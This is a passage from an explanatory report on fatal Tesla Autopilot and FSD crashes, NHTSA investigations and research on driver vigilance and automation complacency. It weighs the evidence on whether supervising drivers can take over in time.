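| 7.7 | From here on, the car detects no force on the steering wheel |
| About 4 | Another car passes in front of the lorry, which then begins to cross |
| 0 | The Model 3 hits the trailer at 69 mph |

Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, and neither the car nor the driver braked or steered. The only early clue was that the lorry slowed at its stop sign but never fully stopped. After it began to cross, the driver had under four seconds, and braking from 69 mph needed about 2.2 of them, which left him at most 1.8 seconds to react. At the 55 mph limit, he would have had about 3.2 seconds to react from the same point. He drove this route to work every day. He had been using Autosteer for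 less than ten seconds, so long, monotonous supervision on that trip cannot explain why he failed to respond.

The crash at Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 combined both kinds of error. Autopilot steered a Model X travelling south on Highway 101 left into the gore before an exit. The car gave no alert, failed to detect the crash attenuator, a cushion on the end of the concrete barrier, and hit it at about 71 mph (114 km/h). The NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera images, and found that the missing stripes in the gore had probably not contributed.

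According to the NTSB's preliminary report of June 2018, the car began to steer left about seven seconds before the crash, while following another vehicle. Four seconds before the crash, it was no longer following a vehicle. In the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to almost 71 mph, because the driver had earlier set a higher cruising speed. He didn't brake or steer, and the NTSB found that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

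Seven seconds is long for an error of commission, but the movement was slight at first and resembled an ordinary bend in the lane, so it was harder to notice than Lambert's swerves. By the time the car began to accelerate, the driver had little more than a second left to start braking, although steering back would have taken less room. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived the impact if the attenuator had been working. Another car had crushed it 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it.

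The fourth crash happened at Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went through the junction at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. To stop in time, McGee would have had to brake about two seconds, or some 50 metres, before reaching the Tahoe.

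### The Key Largo verdict

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and a federal jury in Miami heard the case in 2025. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control's braking, and Tesla said no car of that time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had allowed Autopilot to run on a road it was not designed for and had encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

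On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to McGee and one-third to Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including roughly $43 million as its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The verdict is more relevant to legal responsibility than to whether drivers can take control in time. A driver searching the floor of the car would have missed the junction with almost any warning, however early, except a loud alarm, and his foot on the pedal makes it harder to argue that the software failed. The jury still assigned Tesla part of the blame, rejecting its position that a manufacturer bears no responsibility when a supervising driver is inattentive.

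### How long hazards were in view

The four crashes were chosen because they were fatal and thoroughly investigated, so they may not be typical. The EA22002 review covers more crashes. In 109 of its frontal collisions, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The right-hand column below shows how much of that time is left to react if the car is travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) and has to stop completely, which takes up the last 2.3 seconds.

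| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Time left to start braking, at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | At least 7.7 seconds |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 2.7 to 7.7 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | None to 2.7 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | None |

In more than half of these crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and NHTSA concluded that attentive drivers would have avoided such crashes. The logs are evidence that the drivers were not watching. In 135 incidents where the agency could trace the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either never braked or did so less than a second before impact, and 78 per cent either never steered or did so less than a second before impact.

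In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. The crash closely resembled the one in Williston seven years earlier. NHTSA inspected the scene and judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. In March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina, where both the bus and the child would also have been visible.

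Another result in the table is less favourable to Tesla. In the 2-to-5-second group, the largest of the four, a driver at motorway speed had less than three seconds to start braking in time to stop, and sometimes could not have stopped in time at all. Drivers of slower cars would have had more time, and NHTSA points out that braking late still softens an impact. But "visible" means only that the hazard was in sight, and the driver also had to realise that the car was not going to brake, as in the roadworks example.

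The review covers only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers take back control in time. Tesla's records are also incomplete. NHTSA found that the company mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners, and only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, after Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings to inattentive drivers. NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

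### Autopilot switching off just before impact

At an earlier stage of the same investigation, NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles on motorways. The investigation's most disputed finding was that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than one second before the first impact. Some critics took this as evidence that Tesla had programmed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could say the system was not driving when the car crashed.

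The finding does not prove that. In most of the 16 crashes, the collision warning came on just before impact, and in about half, emergency braking activated. A car that recognises an obstacle only at the last moment would be expected to warn and brake almost at once, and Tesla's current manual lists emergency braking among the events that switch off FSD. A driver who grabs the wheel in the last second also ends Autosteer. NHTSA did not state what ended Autopilot in each crash or accuse Tesla of hiding anything.

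Switching the system off just before a crash would also do little to keep the crash out of the official count. NHTSA asked Tesla for every crash in which the system had been engaged within the 30 seconds beforehand, and its investigation of FSD in poor visibility uses a 15-second window. The four seconds that Musk cited when disputing the Cybertruck driver's story fall well inside both windows.

A company's true statement that Autopilot was off at the moment of impact can mislead the public, because the system may have been steering until half a second earlier. Such a statement means little without the time and cause of the disengagement.

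The handover came too late to help the driver, because nobody can assess a scene and stop a car in under a second. The drivers could have acted long before, since the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds in the crashes with video. But in the eleven crashes with detailed data, none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though the cars had registered hands on the wheel in all eleven. At 65 mph, a driver has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle to stop in time, so they did nothing while braking would still have worked.

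### Glare, fog and dust

Two investigations concern FSD rather than Autopilot, and the older one deals directly with warnings. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. An engineering analysis is the step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

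FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and to alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) calls this the degradation detection system. It is meant to prompt the driver to take over when FSD would otherwise fail without warning. Detecting poor visibility is difficult because a camera dazzled by a low sun still produces an image, and the software has to recognize from that image that part of the road is missing.

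NHTSA's evidence suggests that the system often fails to warn drivers in time. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is reviewing six more incidents. It suspects the true number is higher, because Tesla said that limits in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

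The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA the following June and began work on an update to the detection software the day after. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla has also said that "direct photon counting", a newer technique that uses the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture, removes the problem of glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

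In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla, among many other things, for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a use for radar, which the company had given up, but the contents are not public.

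In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A silent yellow alert annoys drivers less when it is unnecessary, but it is easier to miss, especially for drivers who are looking elsewhere and need it most.

NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obscurity, such as fog, after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. The answers would show how much of the driver's time to react passes before any warning. If fog comes into view six seconds before the car would reach a stopped vehicle and the software needs four seconds to recognise it, even an instant alert leaves the driver two seconds, less than a car at 70 mph needs to stop.

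The letter also asks whether Tesla's advertising matches what the system can do, quoting a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. In October, after a Tesla had driven into a patrol car at a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way.

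### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The second FSD investigation is about the software doing things it shouldn't. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 as PE25012, a preliminary evaluation, which is the first formal stage. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. It lists no deaths.

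Most of the reports describe the car either entering a junction against a red light or turning or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. For red lights, NHTSA counted 18 complaints, one media report and six crashes, four of which caused injuries. Several of these incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so they were probably not due to chance. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. For oncoming traffic, the agency had 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports. In some of these incidents, the driver appeared to have little warning or opportunity to intervene.

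How much time the driver has depends on the manoeuvre. At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop. A car that pulls away at two metres per second squared, a normal start, takes about three seconds to cover its first 10 metres, and the driver can stop it almost at once because it is still moving slowly. That is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the light, but one waiting at a junction may well be looking elsewhere. A lane change into oncoming traffic is much harder to correct. Two cars heading towards each other, each travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), close a gap of 100 metres in two and a half seconds, and in that time the driver has to notice the move, understand it and steer back.

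NHTSA's investigation centres on whether some of FSD's actions, when the driver does not expect them, "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, that would change the legal as well as the practical meaning of supervision, because Tesla's instructions assume that an attentive driver can always correct the car.

By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, and had added railway crossings to the list of violations. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla whether the car alerted the driver in each incident, and whether and how long before the violation it issued a "Take Over Immediately" request. For every crash, Tesla must also provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and judge whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

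The public record of more recent deaths lacks timelines like this. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reported on a Model Y that was turning left when it killed a teacher and mother of five from Batavia. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged in both cases, but that alone does not establish whether the software or the driver made the fatal move. Tesla redacted the details in the New Jersey case.

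Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reported two deaths involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. The deaths cast doubt on NHTSA's earlier view that sudden slowing posed a low hazard. The cars may have stopped by mistake, or they may have been following the procedure that slows the car to a halt when the driver no longer responds. Tesla redacted the reasons here too, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drivers had any warning or how many seconds they had to move the cars.

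## Do drivers keep watching a car that rarely makes mistakes?

The crash records don't show why so many drivers did nothing when braking would still have prevented the crash. They may have been unusually careless. Or almost anyone who watches a machine that rarely fails may check it less over time, in which case drivers could become less attentive as the software improves. Psychologists began studying the second possibility in the 1940s.

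### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes late in their watch. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of the task. Volunteers watched a blank clock face for two hours as its pointer moved one small step every second. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later one, Mackworth reported in 1948.

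Psychologists now call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Volunteers did better when they took half-hour rests between watches, or when they heard after each signal whether they had caught it. A supervising driver rarely gets such feedback, because nothing alerts the driver to a missed error that does no harm.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that better automation leaves operators with rarer, harder interventions and less preparation for them. The paper dealt mainly with control rooms in industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, yet they leave the operators whatever they can't automate, including checking that the machinery works and taking over when it doesn't. Mackworth's result makes the checking difficult. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot attend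 effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is difficult because operators who no longer run the process by hand lose practice and no longer have an up-to-date picture of it, but they have to step in when something abnormal has happened and they need more skill than usual.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed a third line of work, on why people check reliable automation less. In a typical experiment, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed, and they caught far fewer when the system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. The difference largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people shift limited attention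 from tasks a machine seems to be handling to tasks they must do themselves. Checking a system less because it has been reliable so far is called *automation complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it.

A driver may be distracted by a phone, a conversation or their own thoughts. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* lists deliberate distraction, such as using the car's entertainment system, and mind-wandering during monotonous driving. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits* reports that NASA researchers found the same pattern in highly automated cockpits, where pilots had more trouble monitoring the automation as it became more foolproof. "If you're sitting there watching the system and it's doing great, it's very tiring," said Casner of NASA.

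Driving differs from watching a clock face because the view changes constantly, and a car swerving out of its lane is much easier to notice than a pointer that moves twice as far as usual. But a driver has seconds to work out what has gone wrong, while the operator of a chemical plant may have minutes.

### How reliability weakens checking

A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year with the system always on would meet a serious error once a month if the software made one per 1,000 miles, and once every four years or so if it made one per 50,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is 33 hours between errors in the first case and nearly 1,700 in the second. Mackworth's volunteers missed a quarter of their signals even though one came every two and a half minutes on average.

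The table assumes that errors occur at random. The last column shows the share of errors that drivers of the other cars could miss while facing the same risk as a driver who misses 2 per cent in the least reliable car. The 2 per cent figure is only an illustration.

| Miles per serious error | Errors a year | Chance of no error in the first year | Share the driver can miss at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
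| 1,000 | 12 | Practically none | 2% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 30% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 0.24 | 79% | 100% |

The driver of the first car sees a mistake every month, which shows that checking is worthwhile. About four in five drivers of the last car see none in their first year. If they check the car's behaviour every ten seconds, each of them will have made 144,000 checks and found nothing. Each check takes a little effort, so their own experience gives them good reason to check less.

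This doesn't necessarily make the more reliable car more dangerous. The number of uncorrected errors is the number of errors times the share the driver misses. If a car made one error per 50,000 miles, a driver who missed them all would be no worse off than the driver of the first car. Smaller improvements are riskier. If the software improves from one error per 1,000 miles to one per 2,000, and the share missed rises from 2 to 10 per cent, uncorrected errors become two and a half times as frequent.

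Krikorian argues similarly about his own crash, according to the summary reproduced in jmason.ie's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD*. He says that an unreliable machine keeps people alert and a perfect one needs no supervision, but drivers stop paying attention to one that works almost perfectly. The table supports this only if attention falls faster than the software improves. Lambert estimates that FSD version 14 drives a couple of thousand miles between critical interventions, which would put it near the second row, where the driver still has to catch nearly every error.

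### Drivers who saw the hazard and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes the most direct test of this, three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The cars' automation was highly reliable but not perfect, and the experiments did not test Tesla's cars or software. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary object, either a car or a garbage bag. The Tesla that hit a stationary fire engine in Culver City in 2018 had also been following a vehicle that moved out of the lane.

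The researchers tried to keep drivers engaged with reminders to supervise and explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still crashed while looking at the object. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent.

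Victor and colleagues call the cause an expectation mismatch. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to deal with it. As in the roadworks example, they could not tell at first whether the car was about to brake. A driver whose car has just handled half an hour of traffic without a mistake will tend to assume that it will brake, and wait. The drivers who crashed were therefore watching the road without checking the car's behaviour.

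The 28 per cent figure probably overstates how many drivers would let a car hit a stationary vehicle on a public road. Drivers on a test track may believe that nobody would let them come to harm, and some may have judged that hitting a garbage bag did not matter. But these drivers had used the system for only half an hour, whereas Krikorian had used his for months, and longer use may make drivers less watchful. If drivers missed 28 per cent of errors in ordinary use, the software would need to make no more than one serious error per 14,000 miles to match the first row of the table.

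Simulator studies show a weaker effect. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving a simulator manually with people supervising a system that let them take their hands off the wheel. Those supervising made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed. A manual driver can slow down when a pedestrian walks towards the kerb, whereas someone supervising may wait to see whether the car slows.

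*On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* recorded changes over simulated drives that lasted only ten minutes. The participants were university students and staff, and the researchers cautioned that the same changes might take longer to appear in a real car. Neither simulator study used Tesla software.

### Where Autopilot drivers look

Evidence about real Teslas comes largely from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes its method as naturalistic driving, in which researchers fit cars with cameras and recorders and let people drive as they normally would for days, months or years. Earlier studies of this kind concentrated on crashes and near-crashes and relied on people to label the video by hand. The MIT team also wanted to study the uneventful miles, and used software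 to help process the recordings.

Morando and colleagues (2021) used these recordings to compare where drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off. The study did not cover FSD. The wider project had recorded Model S and Model X owners over nearly 500,000 miles, Electrek reported. According to Fleet Management Weekly's *MIT Study*, the study's sample was 290 separate disengagements. *Tesla Drivers More Distracted With Autopilot Engaged, Study Finds* describes the sample as 290 people, which is unlikely because the whole project had 122 participants, according to Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026).

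When Autopilot was on, drivers' glances away from the road lasted longer on average than when they drove manually, and they were less likely to look at the mirrors and side windows. Daily Quiddity's *Important issue with Teslas Autopilot* (2021) quotes the researchers' suggested explanation that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that its good performance reinforces the misunderstanding.

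The comparison looks at the same driver on the same road a few seconds apart, so the result does not depend on what kind of person buys a Tesla. But drivers choose when to switch Autopilot off, often because they are about to change lanes or leave the motorway, which requires more mirror checks. Some of the difference in mirror checks may therefore be due to the manoeuvre and not Autopilot. The longer glances away from the road are harder to explain this way.

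### How habits change over the first month

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues studied people who had borrowed a Volvo S90 for a month. The study was a collaboration between MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with lane centring. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

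*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) first reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. IIHS later found errors in how its team had coded the video and raised the figure to more than three times, among ten drivers. In the corrected results, these drivers also became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

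In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed that group and added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. In the reanalysis, the factor of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. Compared with the first two weeks of Pilot Assist, the odds of driving with both hands off the wheel rose about tenfold. Both ratios look large partly because the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel started so low, rising from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent.

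Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so each group drove a different version. The June 2017 update kept the steering active in some places where it had previously cut out. The July 2018 update made the warnings more insistent. The table gives the share of time that drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and a hand, such as holding a phone, using the controls, eating or grooming.

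| Group | Software | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 drivers | Original | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B, 10 drivers | After first update | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C, 9 drivers | After both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks but more distracted with it in the last two, which is consistent with growing complacency. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning, roughly twice as much as when driving manually. Its members drove more and used the automation more, and the researchers had stressed the system's benefits to them, while telling groups A and B mainly about its limits. The study cannot separate these influences from the effect of the software.

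The figures for groups A and B are based on very little driving, since group A used Pilot Assist for only one hour in the last two weeks and group B for about 36 minutes. Group A's odds of distraction rose an estimated threefold or slightly more, but the margin of error ran from no change to an elevenfold increase. Group B's increase came almost entirely from eating, grooming and similar tasks, while its use of phones and controls fell. The results are better evidence that distraction increased than of how much it increased.

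In a companion study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system. Together, the participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, in software versions from 2021.4.12 to 2022.16.3. The researchers analysed the time from ten seconds before each of the car's reminders to hold the wheel until ten seconds after it.

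Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of the reminders in the first week and 43 per cent in the fourth. The share they spent on phones, food and other things unrelated to driving rose by nine points.

Around the ordinary reminders, drivers still spent about as much time looking at the road as before. Glances down or over the shoulder rose by nine percentage points, but glances at the car's central screen fell by eight. Video of the drivers' eyes was missing for about a third of these reminders because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems.

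The study covered only the time around reminders, so it does not show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. It also does not show what habits they settled into after the first month, and its participants were still getting used to an unfamiliar car. Its findings agree with the Volvo results on hands and side activities, but give weaker support to the idea that Autopilot drivers soon stop looking at the road.

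### The evidence that Autopilot drivers stay alert

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the same MIT project. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) examined 18,928 occasions on which drivers switched Autopilot off. They classed 8,729 of these as "tricky situations", in which a driver who failed to respond could have been in danger. Several people reviewed each tricky situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver always had. The researchers called this "functional vigilance".

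Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology forum Slashdot, breaks down a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. The driver acted before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of them and responded quickly once it had in 4.5 per cent. The remaining 4.9 per cent fell under "other". None of the situations involved a slow response or a missed signal. The drivers had covered 323,384 miles, 34.8 per cent of them on Autopilot.

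This is a far larger sample of real takeovers than any of the studies above, and it came from everyday driving. It is also consistent with Morando's findings. Drivers can look away for longer and still respond in time if they recognise the places where Autopilot tends to fail and look up before reaching them. A participant who commented on Rei's summary described doing this. He had learned that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits, and rarely thought about the cameras in his car.

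But the study looked only at times when drivers switched Autopilot off. If a driver failed to notice an error and the car got through anyway, Autopilot stayed on and the event was not in the sample. Only a crash, or a close call that made the driver react, would have revealed such a lapse, and the data contained no crashes. The study is therefore poor at finding times when drivers should have taken over and did not, though it shows well how they behave when they do.

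Even taken at face value, a record of no misses in 8,729 situations is consistent with a miss rate as high as one in about 2,900, by the rule of thumb used earlier for error-free miles. The real uncertainty is larger, because the situations came from a limited number of drivers and reflect their habits. In a fleet of hundreds of thousands of cars, one miss in several thousand situations would still produce many crashes.

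Edward Niedermeyer objected to the study's sample in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, an article in The Drive. Drivers who borrowed MIT's cars had passed checks of their criminal and driving records and received more training than an ordinary buyer. Owners who drove their own cars had volunteered, many through online forums, and Niedermeyer suspected that Tesla enthusiasts would drive carefully in a study that might vindicate the company. He disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter. Fridman and colleagues acknowledged that Tesla owners tend to be technically minded, that the sample had no teenage drivers and that problems might emerge over longer periods.

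The software in use at the time limits the result more than the sample does. Fewer than a quarter of the cars had Tesla's second generation of Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles came from older software. The figures imply one tricky situation for every 13 miles on Autopilot, so drivers were often reminded that the system could fail. Fridman and colleagues gave this as one of two likely reasons for their result. The other was that drivers learn the system's limits by using it. If the frequent reminders kept drivers watchful, the study does not contradict Bainbridge, because its drivers were using an unreliable system and would be expected to become less vigilant as it improved.

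Musk cited the paper as evidence that Autopilot drivers remain vigilant. Niedermeyer quotes him as saying earlier that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the problem is "more one of complacency" than of misunderstanding the system.

NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of Level 2 driving automation functions* recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes among people driving Level 2 cars from several makers, including Tesla. It found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and whether the systems were on, and a separate analysis of longer drives gave similar results. This counts against the idea that supervising automation immediately makes drivers dangerously inattentive. With only 71 events, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

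Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About two-thirds of the clips come from carmakers' own systems and the rest from openpilot, an add-on system. The study does not focus on Tesla drivers or measure where drivers were looking. The analysis focused on 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off. Many drivers were evidently watching closely enough to step in without waiting for the system to switch off.

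The drivers did not always act early enough to keep a comfortable margin. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5 per cent of them the time to a possible collision fell further after the driver took over. This does not prove the drivers were inattentive, because the gap keeps shrinking for a moment even after an alert driver brakes. Like the MIT study, this one includes only drivers who took over.

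### Do trained supervisors do better?

If private drivers lose attention because they are neither trained nor paid to watch, professionals should do better. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a prototype self-driving Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to supervise it, and Uber said it trained its safety drivers to keep their hands close to the wheel.

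The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed. It was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) when its sensors first registered Herzberg, about six seconds before impact. The software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was necessary 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic behaviour, and had not designed the system to alert the driver, so Vasquez got no warning.

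Police found from the in-car video that Vasquez had looked down towards her right knee 166 times in the 21 minutes and 48 seconds before the crash. These glances averaged about two and a half seconds and totalled 6 minutes and 47 seconds, or 31 per cent of the time. The last one lasted 5.3 seconds and ended half a second before impact. She turned the wheel less than a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact.

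Police concluded that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme and that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Vasquez told the NTSB that she had been watching system messages on the centre console. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. In its final report in 2019, the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight of its safety drivers and inadequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors.

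One distracted employee is weak evidence about trained supervisors in general, and others have done well, including AMCI's testers and, according to Tesla, its engineering fleet in Europe. But AMCI's testers were looking for errors and found them often. Vasquez had a long, quiet shift with little to find, which is much closer to Mackworth's clock test. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, saw similar inattention when it let employees use an early motorway system. Cameras showed some of them on their phones, putting on make-up or asleep, and the company gave up on designs that relied on a person to take over.

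These cases are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that expertise does not prevent complacency. How often supervisors encounter errors, and whether anyone notices when they stop watching, seem to matter at least as much as training. Uber had earlier put two employees in each car, one to take over and one to monitor the system's performance and label data. When it cut this to one, some staff warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, with two employees in the front seats.

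## Can the car make its driver pay attention?

Training and good intentions do not reliably keep people watching the road, so carmakers also equip cars with *driver monitoring*, the sensors and alerts used to check on drivers. Tesla has used a sensor that detects force on the steering wheel and a camera that films the driver, along with warnings and temporary bans.

### What the sensors can detect

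The older check measures *torque*, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the car detects none for some time, it displays a reminder, and the warnings escalate if the driver does nothing. Cristovao writes in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* that the checks are roughly 30 to 60 seconds apart and that Tesla has changed this interval over the years.

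Torque is a poor measure of attention. Cristovao points out that drivers who are watching the road with their hands on the wheel sometimes get a reminder because they aren't pushing hard enough. Pushing on the wheel also doesn't show where the driver is looking. The interval between reminders is long compared with the time a crash takes. At 70 mph (113 km/h) a car covers 900 metres in half a minute. In the Delray Beach crash the car registered no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, which is too short a lapse to trigger a reminder at such intervals. NHTSA found that drivers in its review of Autopilot crashes had crashed even though they met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged.

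The newer check uses a cabin camera near the rear-view mirror. It began detecting inattentive drivers on Autopilot in 2021, according to the release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*. A camera can follow the driver's head and eyes and recognise a phone in their hand, which a steering-wheel sensor cannot do.

However, according to Tesla's 2024 release notes, in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the camera needed enough light and a clear view of the driver's arms and eyes, without sunglasses. Otherwise the car relied mainly on torque on the steering wheel. By July 2026, Tesla's New Zealand owner's manual stated that the camera does not need to see the eyes fully and stays active when the driver wears sunglasses. Digital Trends (2026) still attributes the older restriction to the owner's manual, so the rule may depend on the edition of the manual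 or the software version.

A camera that tracked a driver's eyes perfectly still could not show whether the driver is checking what the car does. In the test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 28 per cent of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, though a camera would have classed them as attentive.

### How Tesla relaxed the steering-wheel check

On New Year's Eve 2022, a Twitter user proposed that people with more than 10,000 miles on FSD Beta should be able to turn off the steering-wheel reminder. Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan". The Intercept (2023) reported that NHTSA was looking into the exchange. The proposal would have exempted the most experienced users, whom Musk had earlier linked to serious accidents.

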